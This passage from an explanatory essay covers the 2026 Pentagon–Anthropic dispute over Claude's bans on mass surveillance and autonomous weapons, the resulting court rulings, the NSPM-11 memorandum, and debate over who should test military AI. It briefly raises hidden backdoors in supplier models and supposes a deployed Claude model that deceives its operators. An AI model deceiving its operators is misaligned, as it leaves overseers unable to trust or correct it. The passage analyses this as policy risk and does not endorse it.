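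Rules against such uses can directly interfere with operations. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to force a company to drop two of these rules.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That fall, the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

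Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude couldn't yet be relied on to fight without human control, given the harm a mistake would do. The company also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that a promise to obey the law therefore gave too little protection. The bans on both uses existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

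In making the Pentagon's case, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had proposed a phone call whenever the military needed an exception. If that account is right, the Pentagon's objection is strong, since a commander in combat can't wait for a company's permission. An elected government also has a better claim than a private company to decide how its country fights.

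Michael also warned that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain backdoors. His evidence of hostility included a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

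It is reasonable to fear a supplier's black box, and Crypto AG's customers would have been wise to do so. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before using it, and a model doesn't change once it is in place. Tests can't cover every input, so a hidden weakness could survive them, though that is equally true of models from Anthropic's competitors.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defense work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

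The dispute weakens the argument that agencies will insist on models they can trust. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for one kind of work, and the Pentagon demanded the right to decide that for itself. It may have intended to decide carefully. The Pentagon is documented to have wanted the limits removed and to have punished Anthropic for keeping them. But the public accounts describe no plan to use Claude for autonomous killing or mass surveillance, so the claim that the Pentagon wanted to do either is only a suspicion.

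Hegseth and Trump made the decisions, and nothing public suggests that the NSA was involved. According to news reports cited in the case, the NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos model around April, weeks after its parent department had called the company a risk.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts and got opposite results.

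On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the label that rested on the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin found that the distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism, and that the government had illegally retaliated against protected speech. She was struck by an email that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close". She agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

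On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other label, which rested on a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" could manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court held that good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Nor did it matter that Anthropic couldn't change models already in use, because the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic shapes in training. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

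Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law's list of threats, which includes sabotage, referred to deceptive acts, not restrictions that a supplier states openly. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and other former national security officials supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s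 Case Next?*, 2026). The second label remains in effect in the meantime.

The majority's reading could affect safety work far beyond this contract. Developers make models refuse dangerous requests largely by training them to. If that training counts as manipulating the model, however good the reason, the Pentagon could treat almost any built-in safety limit it dislikes as a supply chain risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". So the department was worried about limits Anthropic might add later as well as the two it already had.

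The case also bears on where safety work should be done. Anthropic could refuse in public and then sue, while a safety office inside the Pentagon that objected to the same uses could have done neither, and outsiders might never have heard of the disagreement. But being outside the government didn't protect Anthropic from retaliation, so formal independence may not be enough.

### The rule against switching models off

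NSPM-11 came out while both cases were in progress. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

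Any careful customer would want a similar rule. The hospital in Ohio wouldn't buy a router that its maker could turn off during a billing dispute. The rule would also have required little technical change from Anthropic, since it already could not alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems.

The rule could do more harm if a model went wrong. Suppose Anthropic discovered in its own laboratory that a Claude model already in military use sometimes deceives its operators. It could warn the Pentagon, but only the government could take the model out of service. That works well if officials act on the warning, but they may not if the model is in the middle of an operation they don't want to interrupt. An agency that kept ETERNALBLUE to gather intelligence might also be slow to give up a useful model.

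The memorandum doesn't expressly forbid usage limits like Anthropic's, but Klare reads it as an order to end any program with corporate conditions that the government hasn't approved. A company that wants defense contracts may avoid setting such limits in case that reading is right.

NSPM-11 forbids surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful". This is a real limit, but it does not answer Anthropic's objection that the law permits too much. The memorandum also forbids "ideological bias", which covers political slant but does not clearly cover errors that fall on one group of innocent people. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, so the people who want the intelligence also decide how much protection citizens get.

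### Who wants safety work inside security agencies

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, makes the fullest case for in-house safety work. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by him and Horowitz, he thinks the government must learn to check models itself because it depends on ones that it didn't build and can't replicate. It would need its own test range, standard methods and independent evaluators. Under Joe Biden, testing of the most advanced models went through NIST and was voluntary. Nguyen prefers to make testing a condition of the contract, so that an agency can reject a model that fails.

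His argument is convincing for models that agencies run themselves, because the agencies would suffer from a bad test, but less so for models that only the public uses, where the agencies' mistakes would harm others.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the other essay, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He agrees that responsibility should run through the chain of command. But he doubts people will trust this administration to respect its own written limits, and asks what the country gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

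Hickok objects to choosing an intelligence agency at all. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA early access to models trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people, but doesn't mention privacy or civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC similarly complains that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights (EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)).

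The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, thinks the usual idea of AI safety is too narrow. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that officials' focus on the hypothetical use of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons had drawn attention away from what armed forces were already doing with AI, such as surveillance and choosing targets. They suggested that commercial models and personal data might have to be kept out of military systems altogether. People who accept this argument will see security institutions as a source of the danger and won't want them to define it. But these institutions also have secure buildings, experts in attack and the authority to act quickly, so people who worry mainly about models escaping human control may see them as useful allies.

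The Brennan Center wants Congress to consider creating and funding an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Such an authority could publish findings that the NSA would keep secret, but it would have to hire the kind of experts NIST lacked when it approved Dual EC. Nguyen would leave more of the testing inside the agencies, but he doesn't want the executive branch alone to decide what counts as unlawful surveillance of Americans, and he asks Congress to write that limit into law.
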